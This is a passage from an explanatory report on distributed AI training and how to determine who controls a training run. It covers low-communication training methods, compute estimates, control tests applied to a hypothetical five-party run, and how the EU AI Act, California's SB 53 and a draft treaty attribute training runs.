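# How to measure centralised control over distributed AI training compute

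## Distributed training and the question of who runs it

A training run is the whole computation that produces one set of model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. Until recently, developers put all the chips for training a large language model in one building, because the chips had to exchange data constantly over very fast cables. Newer methods have loosened that requirement, so a company can spread one run over data centres in several regions, and strangers can pool their own chips for a run over the ordinary internet.

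Machines at many addresses and under many names may belong to independent parties who have agreed to work together. They may also be controlled by a single person or organisation, the run's controller, who can decide how the run proceeds, stop it or decide what happens to its result. The two cases can look much alike from outside.

### How a run leaves the data centre

In each step of training, chips pass a batch of text through the model, measure how badly the model predicted it, and calculate a gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the error. The software then shifts every weight slightly in its direction and starts the next step. A large run takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

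Suppose two groups of chips train a model together, and each holds a replica, or full copy, of it. The developer splits every batch evenly between the replicas. They calculate their gradients separately, exchange and average them, and apply the same update. Both then start the next step with identical weights, as if one machine had processed the whole batch. Engineers call this data parallelism, and they call the exchange and averaging synchronisation. In the conventional method, the replicas synchronise at every step, and the message they exchange is about as large as the model.

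Home connections are far too slow for these exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates the time needed for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights (also called parameters). At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take about eight days, and the roughly 235,000 exchanges in the full run would take about 5,000 years.

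The way out is to synchronise less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method whose name stands for distributed low-communication training. Each replica trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data. Only then do the replicas compare notes, by measuring how far each has moved from the common starting point and averaging the movements. With M replicas,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{start}}-\theta_m\right)$$

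where θ_start stands for the weights from which all replicas set out and θ_m for the weights of replica m after its H steps. Take a single weight and two replicas. The weight starts at 1.00; after 500 steps it stands at 0.90 in one replica and 0.80 in the other. The movements are 0.10 and 0.20, their average is 0.15, and plain averaging sets the new shared weight to 0.85. Both replicas restart from there. DiLoCo replaces the plain average with a rule that also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which gave better models in the experiments.

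Douillard and colleagues trained eight replicas of a model and synchronised them every 500 steps, which cut communication by a factor of 500. Their model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 15.02, against 15.30 for a conventional run with the same data and computation. The models were small, with at most 400 million parameters, and the main test started from a model that had already been trained conventionally for 24,000 steps. The approach has since worked at larger sizes. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can supply.

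Training across separate nodes, each a self-contained group of chips at one place, wastes some computation because the replicas drift apart between synchronisations. The waste grows with the number of replicas. Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight reduces quality as much as dividing the training computation by 1.5. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 nodes suggests that a distributed run would need six times the computation of a centralised one. That is expensive, but a determined or well-funded party could pay for it.

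Under data parallelism, every participant needs enough memory for a whole replica of the model. Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers among several nodes, which pass intermediate results along the chain and together make up one replica, so a participant can join with a single chip.

### Distributed and decentralised

The same methods serve a giant company and a crowd of volunteers, and writers often use one word for both. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, proposed two. Distributed training takes place across physically distant pools of chips with a central party coordinating. Decentralised training uses hardware that a community contributes, with no central coordinating party. They set the possibilities out in a grid:

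| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised: Grok 3 (xAI) | Distributed: GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| **Many parties** | Multi-party centralised: hypothetical | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) |

"Decentralised" has no settled meaning in discussions of AI training. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay on AI policy, applies the word to any developer who trains across several data centres, and Epoch AI uses it for both hyperscalers (the companies with the largest data centres) and volunteers. A claim that a training run was "decentralised" may therefore describe only where the hardware was located.

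The grid's rows count the parties who contribute hardware, but the definitions depend on whether anyone coordinates them. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, used as many as 14 nodes on different continents, but *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a permissioned run, meaning that participants needed someone's approval to join. Kryś and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised, and their conference slides mark the absence of a central coordinator as "to be achieved". The lower right cell therefore holds runs with many contributors and an unknown amount of central control, which has to be assessed for each run.

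Technical independence between sites also doesn't settle who controls a training run. *Decoupled DiLoCo* describes a system in which each site trains at its own pace and the others carry on if it fails. But in the accompanying technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), every site sends its weights to one central synchroniser, which merges them and sends back the result. Google runs the whole system, so the controller is known in this case, but an outsider who saw only loosely connected sites that survive each other's failures could easily misjudge who controls them.

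Under the definitions above, one training run from 2026 was distributed, although it looked decentralised. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the company Macrocosmos trained a model on 48 single chips, rented from several providers in five US data centres and linked over the open internet. The work belongs to a programme for decentralised AI, but outsiders could not yet join, and Cruz lists their admission as a future step that would remove "the final centralized pillar". The run ended after about two days because of cost, which suggests that one party was paying.

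### How large these runs are

The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP, that went into it. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and the product by six. Applied to published figures, it gives:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
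| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |

Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table but used by far the least computation, because Macrocosmos stopped training it so early. Headline parameter counts are therefore a poor guide to the scale of a training run.

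In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the day, such as xAI's Grok 4. It also found that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted this because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, was fast enough at its peak to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much money invested in it as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

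The 2026 runs in the table do not continue the earlier twentyfold annual growth. Another year at that rate would have brought a decentralised run to around 10²⁵ FLOP by now. Covenant-72B, the largest of the 2026 runs, used about a twentieth of that, and it was already under way when Epoch AI made its estimate. Three runs are a small sample, and a larger one may be in progress. Still, if frontier training compute has kept growing at its earlier pace, the gap between frontier and decentralised runs has probably widened since December 2025.

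These figures cover only projects that advertise themselves, so they don't set an upper limit on what a rich developer could do by spreading its own hardware across sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated that case and concluded that such a developer could exceed the thresholds in existing and proposed rules while keeping every cluster too small to require registration under any proposal. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has publicly tried with such small nodes, so its results are estimates of what is feasible.

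### Who needs to know

A regulator needs to know who an obligation applies to. Some laws impose duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set amount of computation, which is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. If twenty companies each supply a twentieth of the computation for a run, the regulator has to know whether they are all participants in a joint project or whether one of them is the developer and the other nineteen are fronts for it.

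The problem would be harder for inspectors under a future treaty. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that limits on training work only if dangerous models need large clusters that inspectors can watch. Suppose inspectors found a small cluster of a permitted size. It might be a university's own experiment or one piece of a forbidden run, and Rahman warns that the authorities might be unable to prove that it belongs to anything larger.

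Contributors have their own interest in knowing who controls a run, because they lend their chips partly on the organisers' promise that nobody is in charge. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the startup Pluralis Research, describes how 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days. According to the paper, "no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster", and no participant ever holds the complete weights. The paper also describes a single component, the Authorizer, that admits machines to the run, checks their software, assigns them to a part of the model and limits how fast newcomers enter. Pluralis hosts the services that monitor the run and save its progress. The contributors still play a real part in the work, and a gatekeeper may be the only practical defence against sabotage. But a contributor who took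 the promise literally would want to know who operates the Authorizer and whether the run could continue without that operator.

### Reasons to split a run, bad and good

The practice that worries regulators most is structuring, a term from banking. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so a customer who wants to avoid the report can deposit $9,900 on each of two days. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a ruling from the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, defines structuring as breaking up transactions to evade the reporting rules and notes that it is unlawful in itself. The definition also covers several customers acting at several branches.

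Compute structuring means splitting a training run into parts so that each stays below a regulatory threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws a parallel with money laundering rules and gives the example of an actor who divides a run among several cloud providers, none of which sees enough to file a report. Low-communication training makes this easier because the parts no longer need fast links between them.

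Unlike separate bank deposits, the parts of a structured training run must keep exchanging data for as long as the run lasts, because replicas that don't synchronise become different models. This traffic could help reveal the run, but it is less visible when the exchanges are less frequent. Kryś and colleagues note that the interval for INTELLECT-1 was 38 minutes.

They also raise a nearly opposite worry. Structuring conceals a controller who exists, whereas a true peer-to-peer run, where the participants' machines coordinate directly with one another, might have no controller, and so nobody whom a government could order to stop. Capable models could also spread to many more actors. A finding of central control would therefore increase concern about structuring but reduce the concern that nobody could be ordered to stop the run.

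FinCEN's definition of structuring depends on purpose. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,900 every evening because that is what the till holds is not structuring, and developers also have ordinary reasons to split a training run. The most obvious is electricity supply. The largest runs already draw well over 100 megawatts, and in the United States a request to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid takes over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. The article outlines a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites near power plants with spare capacity, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Parts of this plan have been done at smaller scale. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart at more than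 96% of the speed of a single site. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one big campus wherever they can get enough power.

Private data is another reason to distribute training. Hospitals or carmakers that would never hand their records to an AI company could each train a replica of the model on their own premises and share only the changes in its weights. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training may have a real advantage here, and it could make joint projects between countries easier because the data would not have to cross borders. Universities, which often have a few hundred chips each, could combine them for a training run that none could manage alone.

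Pluralis and several other startups also aim for shared ownership, where a model belongs to the people who trained it, as a counterweight to a handful of very large firms. Shared ownership exists only if control is shared too, whereas a company that distributes training because it is short of electricity can openly be in charge, and a hospital can protect its records whoever coordinates the run.

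## What it means to control a training run

A party can control an entire training run without ever using its power to redirect or stop it. This makes control harder to observe than the things people mistake for it: where the chips are, who owns them, who coordinates the work, who shares an interest in the outcome, and who influences the people who decide.

### What resembles control

Much of the vocabulary comes from Baran (1964), *On Distributed Communications*, which compared physical layouts for a communications network that had to survive an enemy attack. In a centralised network, every station connects to one hub. A decentralised network has several linked hubs, each with its own stations. In a distributed network, stations connect to their neighbours and there is no hub. Baran found that a distributed network with about three times the minimum number of links would keep nearly all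 its surviving stations in contact, even after a very heavy attack. A single telephone company could have owned and run any of these networks, so a network's layout does not show who controls it. Baran also used "distributed" for a network with no centre, whereas Kryś and colleagues use it for training that has a central coordinator.

In 2017, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, distinguished three dimensions of decentralisation. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023), a paper on organisations that operate through blockchain software, summarises them. The architectural dimension concerns how many computers make up a system, the political one how many parties control those computers, and the logical one whether the system's data and interfaces form a single whole. A company that trains a model at five sites is architecturally decentralised but politically centralised.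 Every training run is logically centralised, because its replicas must end up as one set of weights. *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, an essay from the investment firm a16z, argues for using "decentralised" only in the political sense and "redundant" or "fault tolerant" for the architectural one.

*Defining Decentralization* (Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri, 2026) turned the distinction into a counting rule. The analyst picks a subject, such as the training work or the data, and an anchor, such as ownership or authority. λ is the number of places where the subject appears, and μ is the number of separate centres those places belong to under that anchor. The subject is distributed if λ is greater than 1 and decentralised if μ is greater than 1. For the company with five sites, λ is 5 and μ, with ownership as the anchor, is 1. The rule is clear, but the analyst has to identify the centres,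 and any place without a declared owner counts as a centre of its own. If one owner held twenty nodes through twenty shell companies, μ would be 20 until somebody discovered the common owner.

Confusing the layout of a network with who has power over it can affect legal decisions. In 2018 William Hinman, a senior official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said that sales of Ethereum's currency were not securities transactions, and cited the network's "decentralized structure". Walch (2019), in *Deconstructing “Decentralization”*, objected that Hinman had drawn a conclusion about the power of people from a network of computers. Anyone can count the computers, but the developers who decide what software they run are much harder to see. An official who looks only at the computers may conclude that nobody is in charge or can be held responsible. Walch calls this the "Veil of Decentralization".

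Ownership is closer to control, but majority owners can lack control. US regulators who review foreign investment define control as the power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised". Their rule, eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, gives the example of a partnership in which two investors hold 49% each and a general partner holds 2%. The general partner makes all the important decisions and so controls the partnership alone. In a training run, contributors could likewise own 98% of the chips while an organiser with the other 2% decides what all the chips compute.

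The rule also gives two examples in which a US investor owns half of a company and five unrelated foreign investors own a tenth each. The five control the company if they have an arrangement to act together, even an informal one, but not if they have no arrangement. Participants in an open training run will often act alike because they all want a good model, so similar behaviour is weak evidence that one party directs them.

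A coordinator keeps the parts of a training run in step. If a server averages every update it receives, using a formula that the participants chose and can check, its operator coordinates the run but makes no decisions about it. The operator gains some control once they can change the formula or leave out a participant's updates.

Influence works through other people's decisions, and those people can refuse. A chip supplier may strongly influence its customers, but the European Commission's merger guidance (Official Journal of the European Union, 2008) treats economic dependence as control only in exceptional cases, such as when very important long-term supply contracts or loans are combined with structural links between the companies. Franchise agreements and purely financial deals do not normally qualify.

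### Six powers

Federated learning, in which phones or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data, shows where the decisions in a run arise. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes a typical round. A server selects devices that meet its conditions and sends them the current weights and a training program. It then collects their updates, combines them and changes the shared model. The rounds continue until an engineer decides to stop. With the money and the finished weights added, control of a run comes down to six powers:

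- Start and stop the run. A stop is final only if nobody else has a saved copy of the weights and the means to resume.
- Choose the code and data. These include the model's design, the training material and settings such as the size of each step, so this power largely determines what the model becomes.
- Admit or expel nodes. The holder decides whose chips take part, and can end the run by turning everyone away.
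- Merge the updates. Whoever does the averaging can ignore a participant's work or give it extra weight.
- Hold the weights. Anyone with a full copy can use, sell, publish or retrain the model after the run has ended.
- Allocate the money. Chips, electricity and staff all cost money, and some projects also pay their contributors.

The powers overlap, and whoever chooses the code can gain most of the others. If nodes install new versions automatically, whoever writes the code can rewrite the admission rules, change the averaging or add an instruction that sends the weights elsewhere. Control over admission can also extend to nodes that have already joined. In the system that trained Pluralis-8B, as Avraham and colleagues describe it, nodes return to the gatekeeper to refresh their credentials during the run, and an operator can change the admission policy at any point in training.

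Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of centralisation and note that most layouts for networks of chips have at least one. Algorithmic centralisation means that replicas synchronise through a single server. Operational centralisation means that one organisational layer tells each chip what to do, monitors it and manages resources. A run can have either without the other. For example, nodes might average their weights directly with one another while one company assigns all the work, or a single server might merge updates from volunteers who come and go.

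Of the six powers, algorithmic centralisation concerns merging, while operational centralisation concerns admission and the daily running of the nodes. Szeląg and colleagues point out that machine-learning papers often call federated learning decentralised because the data stays with the participants, although every update passes through one server. *A Survey on Federated Learning Systems* (2019) notes that when organisations train together, the server's operator can be a member that dominates the process.

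A run with neither kind of centralisation can still have a controller. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that even when nodes exchange updates directly, someone has to decide which model to train, which algorithm and settings to use, and who repairs the system when it malfunctions. The decision-maker may be a central authority, the participant who proposed the task, or all the participants together under an agreed voting procedure, and a diagram of the network would look the same in each case.

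### Legal and effective control

A party has legal control of a run if ownership, a contract or an official role gives it the right to decide. It has effective control if its decisions take effect in practice. Under guidance in the Official Journal of the European Union, different parties can hold the two kinds of control. The formal holder of a controlling stake may be only a vehicle for someone else, and control then belongs to whoever has the real power to use the rights attached to the stake. The European Commission may look for that party through shareholdings, contracts, sources of finance and family links. It does not have to show that the party has used its influence or will use it, but the possibility of using it must be effective.

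Software can widen the gap between the legal right to control a training run and the practical ability to do so. An engineer who holds the key that authorises new code could redirect a run even if their employment contract forbids it, and a board with the legal right to stop the run might need that engineer's help to do so. An assessment needs to cover both kinds of control, because a court will ask who had the right to decide, while an inspector trying to prevent harm needs to know who could act before a court gets involved. The Commission warns that other branches of law may define control differently, so its guidance is only an analogy for training runs.

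### Three tests

The removal test is whether the run would continue without a given party. The veto test is whether that party can block a change the others want, and the unilateral-change test is whether it can impose a change they don't want. Each test gives the wrong result in some cases.

According to The Defiant's *Buterin Calls for Ethereum Updates to Ensure Blockchain Outlasts Its Developers*, Buterin has proposed something like the removal test for Ethereum, a "walkaway test" that the network would pass by remaining usable even without constant updates. For a training run, an examiner would imagine removing a party along with its chips, servers, keys and money. If the run would stop, the party may be in control. But a run would also stop without its electricity company, which has no say in what the model learns. A worse error is to miss a party that does have control. The author of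 the code may have complete power over a run that would carry on for weeks using the last version. And if one company operates two merging servers under two names, the run would continue without either one. The examiner has to remove both at once, which requires already knowing that the same company operates them.

It is also ambiguous whether a veto counts as control. If five organisations must agree on every change, each has a veto but none can direct the run alone. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide to competition law, distinguishes positive control, where a shareholder can take strategic decisions alone, from negative control, where it is the only shareholder able to block them. If two or more shareholders can block these decisions, they have joint control.

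It also matters what a veto covers. Under eCFR's rule, an investor with 9% of a company's shares has control if its vetoes determine important matters, such as the dismissal of senior executives, but the power to prevent the sale of all the company's assets does not in itself give an investor control. By the same reasoning, a participant who can refuse any change to the code has some control over the whole run, while a hospital that can refuse the use of its own records is protecting itself.

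A veto is weaker when participants can easily leave and continue on their own. In 2016 a hacker took about $50 million of Ethereum's currency, and the developers released new software to take it back. Walch recounts that much of the network adopted the new version, while a smaller group kept the old record going as Ethereum Classic. Neither group could block the other. To continue a training run alone, dissenters need the current weights, the code and enough chips. Under data parallelism they at least have the weights. If the layers are divided among nodes so that nobody holds a whole model, leaving is much harder and a veto is stronger.

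The unilateral-change test comes closest to the everyday idea of being in charge. However, it wrongly counts a saboteur as in control, since they might damage the shared model with corrupted updates even if they have no other say in the run. It also misses the joint control of two equal partners who must agree on everything, because neither can change the run alone. An examiner therefore has to apply the test to groups as well as to single parties.

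It can also be hard to tell whether someone imposed a change or persuaded others to accept it. In September 2018, developers of Bitcoin's software learned of a flaw that could have let someone create coins beyond the fixed limit. According to Walch, fewer than a dozen people decided to announce only a lesser problem, urge operators to install a repair and reveal the rest later. One large group of Bitcoin miners (operators who add new entries to the record) upgraded within 20 minutes of hearing from them. Walch takes this as proof of concentrated power. A more cautious reading is that the operators trusted the developers and could have refused, as some Ethereum users did in 2016. This reading is less plausible for a training run whose nodes install updates automatically, because the operators make no decision.

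The Bitcoin episode also revealed a power that had not been visible in ordinary operation. Two training runs could have identical records of every message and step even if only one organiser had an emergency stop, provided it was never used. Analysing the runs' behaviour could not show which organiser had been able to end the work. A crisis can reveal who has such power, but the absence of a crisis is not evidence that nobody has it. An examiner must therefore look at keys, code and contracts, or arrange a drill in which, for example, one party takes its servers offline for a day.

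### Five organisations and one run

Suppose a startup, a university, a foundation, a hospital group and a cloud company train a model together. Each operates one node of equal size and so supplies a fifth of the computation. Every node holds a full replica of the model, the nodes merge their updates directly with one another, and any four can continue if the fifth drops out.

The startup writes the training program, and all nodes automatically install any version the startup has digitally signed. The university runs the server that admits nodes and renews their passes every day. The foundation pays everyone's costs, one month at a time. The hospital group trains on patient records that never leave its premises, and a contract forbids the others to publish the weights without its consent. The cloud company supplies only its node.

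| Power | Startup | University | Foundation | Hospital group | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and stop | Yes, through the code | Yes, by refusing passes | Yes, at the end of a month | Own node only | Own node only |
| Choose code and data | Yes, except hospital records | Own node's data | Own node's data | Own records | Own node's data |
| Admit or expel nodes | Yes, by rewriting the rules | Yes | No | No | No |
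| Merge updates | Equal share, but can change the method | Equal share | Equal share | Equal share | Equal share |
| Hold the weights | Full copy | Full copy | Full copy | Full copy, and a contractual say over publication | Full copy |
| Allocate money | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The tests give a different pattern for each organisation:

| Party | Would the run stop without it? | Can it block a change? | Can it impose a change? |
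|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | No | Yes, to the code | Yes, on almost anything |
| University | Yes, within a day | Only to membership, and not for long | Yes, to membership |
| Foundation | Yes, within a month | Yes, if the change costs money | Only by threatening to stop paying |
| Hospital group | No | On paper, publication of the weights | No |
| Cloud company | No | No | No |

The startup is the most powerful party, but the removal test doesn't detect its power, because the nodes would continue with the last version they installed if it disappeared. The test overstates the university's power. The run would halt within a day without the university, but the startup could soon release a version that needs no passes. The foundation can end the work but can't direct it unless the others give in to its threats.

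The hospital group has legal but not effective control over publication, because any of the other four could put the weights online in minutes. A court might award damages afterwards, but it could not recall the copies.

Even the startup's power is limited, because the other four have the weights, the money and enough nodes to continue with their own version of the code if they switch off automatic installation. But they would first have to notice a harmful update, and by then it might already have sent the weights elsewhere.

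Suppose the foundation also appoints the startup's director and tells them what to do. The two organisations are then under common control, so their columns must be combined. The foundation can stop the run, block or impose changes, and set the budget, although the two nodes together supply only 40% of the computation. The cloud company still supplies 20% and controls only its own machines.

### What a single score hides

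A measure based on chips would give the original five parties equal scores, but one that combined all six powers would also be misleading. Combined measures of blockchains have the same problem. The Nakamoto coefficient, a measure of concentration, is the smallest number of parties who together control 51% of some part of a system. *Decentralized Systems Aren't* (DSHR's Blog, 2024) lists it for six parts of Bitcoin: 456 for ownership of the coins, 5 each for mining, software development and exchanges, 3 for nodes, and 1 for the client, the program that participants run. The average is 79, which is not close to any of the six values.

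Taking the worst result avoids that problem. Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias (2022), in *SoK*, divide a blockchain into layers such as hardware, software, network and governance. A system fails their Minimum Decentralization Test if a single legal person controls enough of any layer to violate an important property, such as users' privacy or the system's ability to keep working. The five-party run would fail a similar test because of the startup. It would also fail because of the university, which could only interrupt the run briefly, so a pass-or-fail result would not show the difference in their power.

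Ovezik and colleagues suggest that one could instead weight the layers by importance and add them up. For a training run, no fixed set of weights would serve every purpose. A government that wants to halt the five-party run needs the row on starting and stopping, which shows three organisations it could order to act. If it wants to keep the model from spreading, it needs the row on the model weights, which shows five copies to secure. A hospital worried about its records cares most about who can change the code on its node.

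The table also needs a date, because a system's structure can change from one phase to the next. Szeląg and colleagues therefore assess each phase separately. The startup might hand its signing key to a committee of all five organisations halfway through the run, and its column would then look much like the others. When training ends, there are no more nodes to admit, updates to merge or bills to pay for the run, and the remaining power lies with the five organisations that hold the weights.

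## How laws and treaty drafts attribute a run to one actor

Legislators attach duties to a cluster of chips, a model or a legal person rather than writing the six powers into law, and their choice determines what officials have to measure. If the duty falls on a cluster, an inspector counts chips and checks how they connect, and need not know who uses them. If it falls on a model, a regulator adds up the computation used to produce its weights, wherever that took place. If it falls on a legal person, someone has to establish who trained the model and sometimes which companies belong to the same group.

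| Rule | Duties attach to | Main trigger | What officials must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model, and through it a provider | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | All computation behind one set of weights; who put the model on the market |
| California's SB 53 | A legal person | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Who trained the model; the revenue of the whole corporate group |
| US reporting rule (proposed under an order since revoked) | A cluster | More than 10²⁰ operations per second | Speed of the chips and of the links between them |
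| Draft treaty on superintelligence (2025) | A cluster and a run | More than 16 H100-equivalents; more than 10²² FLOP | Speed, memory and location of chips; whether they work together |

### The provider under the EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, a model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission bases its enforcement on its own reading of the Act, set out in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

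A provider is "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. If company A pays company B to train a model and A then sells it under its own name, A is the provider even if B operates the chips. Owning the chips or being able to stop the run does not make anyone a provider.

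Under the guidelines, if a consortium has several people or organisations develop a model for it and places that model on the market, the provider is "usually the coordinator" but may be the consortium itself. The European Commission decides case by case. The guidelines give no criteria for identifying a coordinator, so a university that runs the averaging server and a startup that writes all the code could each count as one. A footnote on whether the original provider or somebody else has modified a model suggests looking at who controls the weights, but that would help little in a joint run where every participant holds a full copy of them.

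A run can also have a controller but no provider. Placing a model on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for money or free. The guidelines also count internal use that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights. A company that trained a model and kept it for private research might therefore not be a provider.

The AI Act's threshold may change. An internal note listed a review of it among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, became applicable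 on 27 July 2026. Its changes include later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that produce sexual images of people without their consent (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*).

### Adding up the computation

Splitting a run across sites or companies does not reduce its total under the EU guidelines. Providers must count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". If they create a model by merging or averaging weights, they must include the compute used to produce those weights. That wording fits the averaging of replicas in low-communication training. If twenty companies each contribute 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold even though no single company comes close to it.

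The European Commission accepts an estimate from the hardware:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

where N stands for the number of chips, L for the time they run in seconds, H for their top speed in FLOP per second and U for the share of that speed they achieve. An H100 has a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so 10,000 of them running for 30 days at 40% perform about 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For a distributed run, one can apply the formula to each site and add the results. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that actually used slightly more than 10²⁵.

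Providers must estimate a model's training compute before the main training run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. The reason given in the Act's preamble for this early deadline is "the upfront allocation of compute resources", which assumes that someone plans the run. In an open network where contributors come and go, each can calculate its own share, but perhaps nobody knows the total in advance.

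The total also includes computation used to generate private training data, even data that the developer throws away. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. Computation that distributed training wastes counts in full. A distributed run will therefore tend to reach a legal threshold with a weaker model than a centralised run would.

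*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for counting training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, in which a model acquires its general abilities. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, recommends leaving out calculations that developers repeat to save memory. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would count all of a project's computation, except for existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. Counting by project would close some gaps, but the total would then depend on who controls the work, because an official would first have to know which companies' experiments belonged to the project.

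Control already affects the EU total when one party continues another's training. Further training by the provider, or on its behalf, belongs to the same model. An outside party that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and company B continues with 2.5 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.15 × 10²⁵. If B works for A, the whole amount counts and A must notify the Commission. If B is independent, A counts only its own share, and B normally has no duties as a provider because it used less than a third of A's computation, even though the weights would be identical in both cases. The Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative, but it would first have to become aware of the model.

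California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuning. A covered model fine-tuned with more compute than that would have counted as a new covered model.

### Developers and affiliates in the United States

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, places its duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Rahman, developers must meet transparency rules, report incidents and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. The act defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or initiated the training of, a model and has used or intends to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP on it. The count includes fine-tuning and other material changes that the developer makes to an existing model.

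The act defines an affiliate as a person who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. This is close to the idea of common control, but the act uses it to add up revenue. A developer is "large", and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The definitions contain no matching rule for adding up affiliates' computing power.

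Before SB 53, the main American threshold was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls it the first living example of a compute threshold. The order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP if they trained mainly on biological sequence data.

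The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed a reporting rule under the order that also covered large clusters. According to Rahman, the rule applied to clusters with a combined speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s, and connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. The four regions in Google's run were linked at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, so they would have counted as separate clusters even though they trained one model for one company.

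The US Senate had passed a newer bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, by the time Rahman wrote in 2026. It would reward people who report illegal chip exports, but it does not address who runs the training.

### Clusters in the draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty is a research proposal, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

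Governments would have to register every "covered chip cluster" and keep it in a declared facility. The term means "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. Chips in different machines form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are "physically co-located".
- The links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.
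- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

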